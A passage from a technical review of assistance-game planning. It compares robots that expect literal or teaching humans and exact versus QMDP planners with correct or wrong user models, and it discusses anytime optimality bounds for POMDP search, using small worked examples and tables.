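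The evidence for the method consists of these proofs and of beliefs calculated for the two-shape game. No people took part.

### If the person is not teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue that it is riskier for a robot to assume that a human is teaching it than to assume that the human is acting literally. They prove that a robot that wrongly expects a literal human to teach does no better than a literal robot paired with a human who does teach. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a robot that expects teaching cannot help. And a human who teaches a literal robot does so because teaching works at least as well as acting literally.

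The block game illustrates the ranking. The table gives the average reward when the short shape has a probability of 0.25 and the human makes no mistakes.

| Robot | Human builds as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expects to be taught | 1.25 | 2 |

If the human builds as if alone, then after every side block the robot that expects teaching becomes certain that the goal is the short shape, but it is right only 40% of the time. It still does better overall if more than a third of people teach.

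Data from real people were less favourable to the robot that expected teaching. In an experiment by Milli and Dragan, 60 participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or carry a penalty. Some participants only collected points, while others knew that a learner would watch them. Robots then inferred from these demonstrations which colours were safe. The robot that expected teaching did significantly worse when people were not teaching than the literal robot did when they were. Even when people were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly. The pilot study of the cooking game, by contrast, favoured the robot that expected signals.

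One cause was that people varied. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. When this mixture was simulated, accuracy fell to 90% for the robot that expected teaching and hardly changed for the literal robot, but the drop was too small to explain the whole result.

A model that fitted people's behaviour better did not help either. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks. In their constructed example, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, while the worse predictor gives them 0.148.

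Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot expecting to be taught responds more to what the person does, however accurate its model, and so gives her more control over the outcome. This answers the objection only for people who understand the robot. In the block game, a person who learns how this robot interprets side blocks can always get the shape she wants, which is impossible with the literal robot at a prior of 0.25. But a person who doesn't know the convention gets the wrong shape 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% with the literal robot.

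### A four-way test

An experiment could separate planner error from a wrong model of the person by varying the planner and the model independently. It would run an exact and an approximate planner, each with a right and a wrong model of a simulated user whose goal the experimenter knows. For each combination, it would measure how well calibrated the assistant's belief about the goal is, how many questions the assistant asks, how much reward it loses and whether it recovers after a correction.

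The two-goal example is small enough to calculate. The user is right 85% of the time, and waiting carries a penalty of 2, so the QMDP assistant asks questions. The table includes two wrong models of the user. The assistant trusts the user slightly too much in one and far too much in the other.

| Planner | Assumed accuracy of answers | Questions | Confidence when acting | Actually right | Reward |
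|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85% (correct) | 1.6 | 93% | 93% | 5.8 |
| Exact | 90% | 1.6 | 96% | 93% | 5.8 |
| Exact | 99% | 1.0 | 99% | 85% | 4.2 |
| QMDP | 85% (correct) | 3.2 | 99% | 99% | 5.2 |
| QMDP | 90% | 1.6 | 96% | 93% | 5.8 |
| QMDP | 99% | 1.0 | 99% | 85% | 4.2 |

With the correct model, QMDP's confidence is fully justified, but it asks twice as many questions as it should and loses 0.6, purely because of planning error. With an assumed accuracy of 99%, both planners ask once and follow the answer, so replacing QMDP with an exact planner would change nothing. The gap between 99% confidence and 85% accuracy suggests that the model of the person is wrong.

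With an assumed accuracy of 90%, the two errors cancel. QMDP is too slow to act, the model makes it too confident, and together they produce the best possible policy. A designer who looked only at reward would conclude that the less accurate model was better, and correcting the model would make the assistant worse. Because the effect of each error depends on the other, testing a new planner with only one model, or a new model with only one planner, can mislead.

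Checking whether an assistant recovers from a mistaken answer helps to identify other causes of error. Suppose the user says "A" by mistake and then "B" three times. An assistant that tracks both goals exactly comes to favour B, even if it trusts the answers too much. An assistant won't favour B if its particles all represent A or if its prior left out B. To tell these two cases apart, the experimenter can restart the belief from the original prior and replay the whole conversation with exact updates. This restores B if sampling dropped it, but not if the prior never included it.

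Carey's faulty robot has a calibrated belief but the wrong reward function, so the test also needs to check how well the model predicts the user's behaviour. Good predictions alone do not show that the assistant will infer the right goal, as Milli and Dragan's example illustrates.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

No published study appears to test both exact and approximate planning with both correct and wrong models of a person whose goal is hidden. None appears to measure how well calibrated the goal belief is under different planners. Most experiments with point-based planners and tree search compare better and worse planning with a correct model, usually without a human goal. The games in Carey and in Milli and colleagues use a wrong model, with planning that is exact or trivial.

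Laidlaw and colleagues tested an approximate planner with right and wrong human models. They trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of eight simulated players, then paired every assistant with every player. Assistants trained with players that combined imitation and planning did best. Those trained with players based on reinforcement learning, which treat people as rational or nearly so, did worst. They measured how much of the house each pair completed and how many actions the player took, but not goal beliefs or questions.

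Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to comparing planners with the same belief. Besides QMDP, they tried an assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for that goal. In the puzzle with two red doors, QMDP kept both likely goals within reach, while the random method sometimes did not. In the one puzzle where the belief was badly wrong, QMDP failed and the random method sometimes helped by luck. The better method therefore depended on the quality of the belief, but a single puzzle is weak evidence. The study reports the average probability given to the true goal, which does not measure calibration.

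### Bounds on an unfinished search

In a large task, there is no exact planner to compare with. Upper and lower bounds calculated during the search can partly replace it, because they show whether more planning could still change a decision. Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, add such bounds to sampling planners. Their method records the probability of each distinct future it has examined and assumes the best or the worst about the rest. In the simplest case, the bounds for a plan are

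$$L=\hat V+(1-P)\,V_{\min},\qquad U=\hat V+(1-P)\,V_{\max}$$

Here P is the total probability of the futures examined so far, V̂ is the reward from those futures weighted by their probabilities, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest possible values of the unexamined futures. The planner rules out an action only when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.

Suppose the two-goal assistant may ask only once. Acting for A is worth exactly 1. The planner has so far examined only one future after asking, which has a probability of 0.595: the goal is A, the user answers "A" and the assistant acts for A. The remaining 0.405 could bring anything from −20 to 10, so asking is worth between −3.0 and 8.5. That range includes 1, so the planner can't yet tell whether asking is better than acting. Once it has also examined the case where the goal is B and the user answers "B",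 the lower bound for asking rises to 4.2. This is more than 1, so acting immediately can no longer be best, even though the planner hasn't examined any wrong answers.

The bounds also account for rare harms that a sample has missed. In the rare-harm example, the assistant acts without asking if all its samples are harmless. Bounds that include the missing 1% put the value of acting between −5.05 and 5, and the value of deferring, at a penalty of 1, between −6.05 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't settle which is better.

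If time runs out while the bounds still overlap, the rule the assistant uses to choose an action matters for safety. Barenboim and Indelman choose the action with the highest lower bound. In the rare-harm case, this rule makes the assistant switch off, which is safe. In the two-goal example, with only one future examined, it makes the assistant act for A without asking. Choosing the action with the highest upper bound would make that assistant ask, but it would bring back the excessive optimism of QMDP. A designer could instead have the assistant keep searching while the bounds overlap, or put off any step that is hard to undo.

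In experiments, choosing by the bounds helped most in small problems. On a 15-step version of the tiger problem, ordinary POMCP scored −5.59, compared with −1.05 when it chose its final action by the bounds and 1.53 when the bounds also guided the search. In a navigation task, ordinary POMCP outscored the version guided by bounds, 68.5 to 61.2. In Laser Tag, a much larger problem, the bounds did not improve performance.

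The method requires discrete states and observations, and a model that gives the probability of each. Its bounds also apply only to the assistant's own model. If the bounds show that one action is best under that model and it turns out badly, more search would not have changed the choice. The cause was either a wrong model or bad luck, such as a mistaken answer from a user who is usually right. One decision isn't enough to tell which, but a calibration check over many decisions often is.
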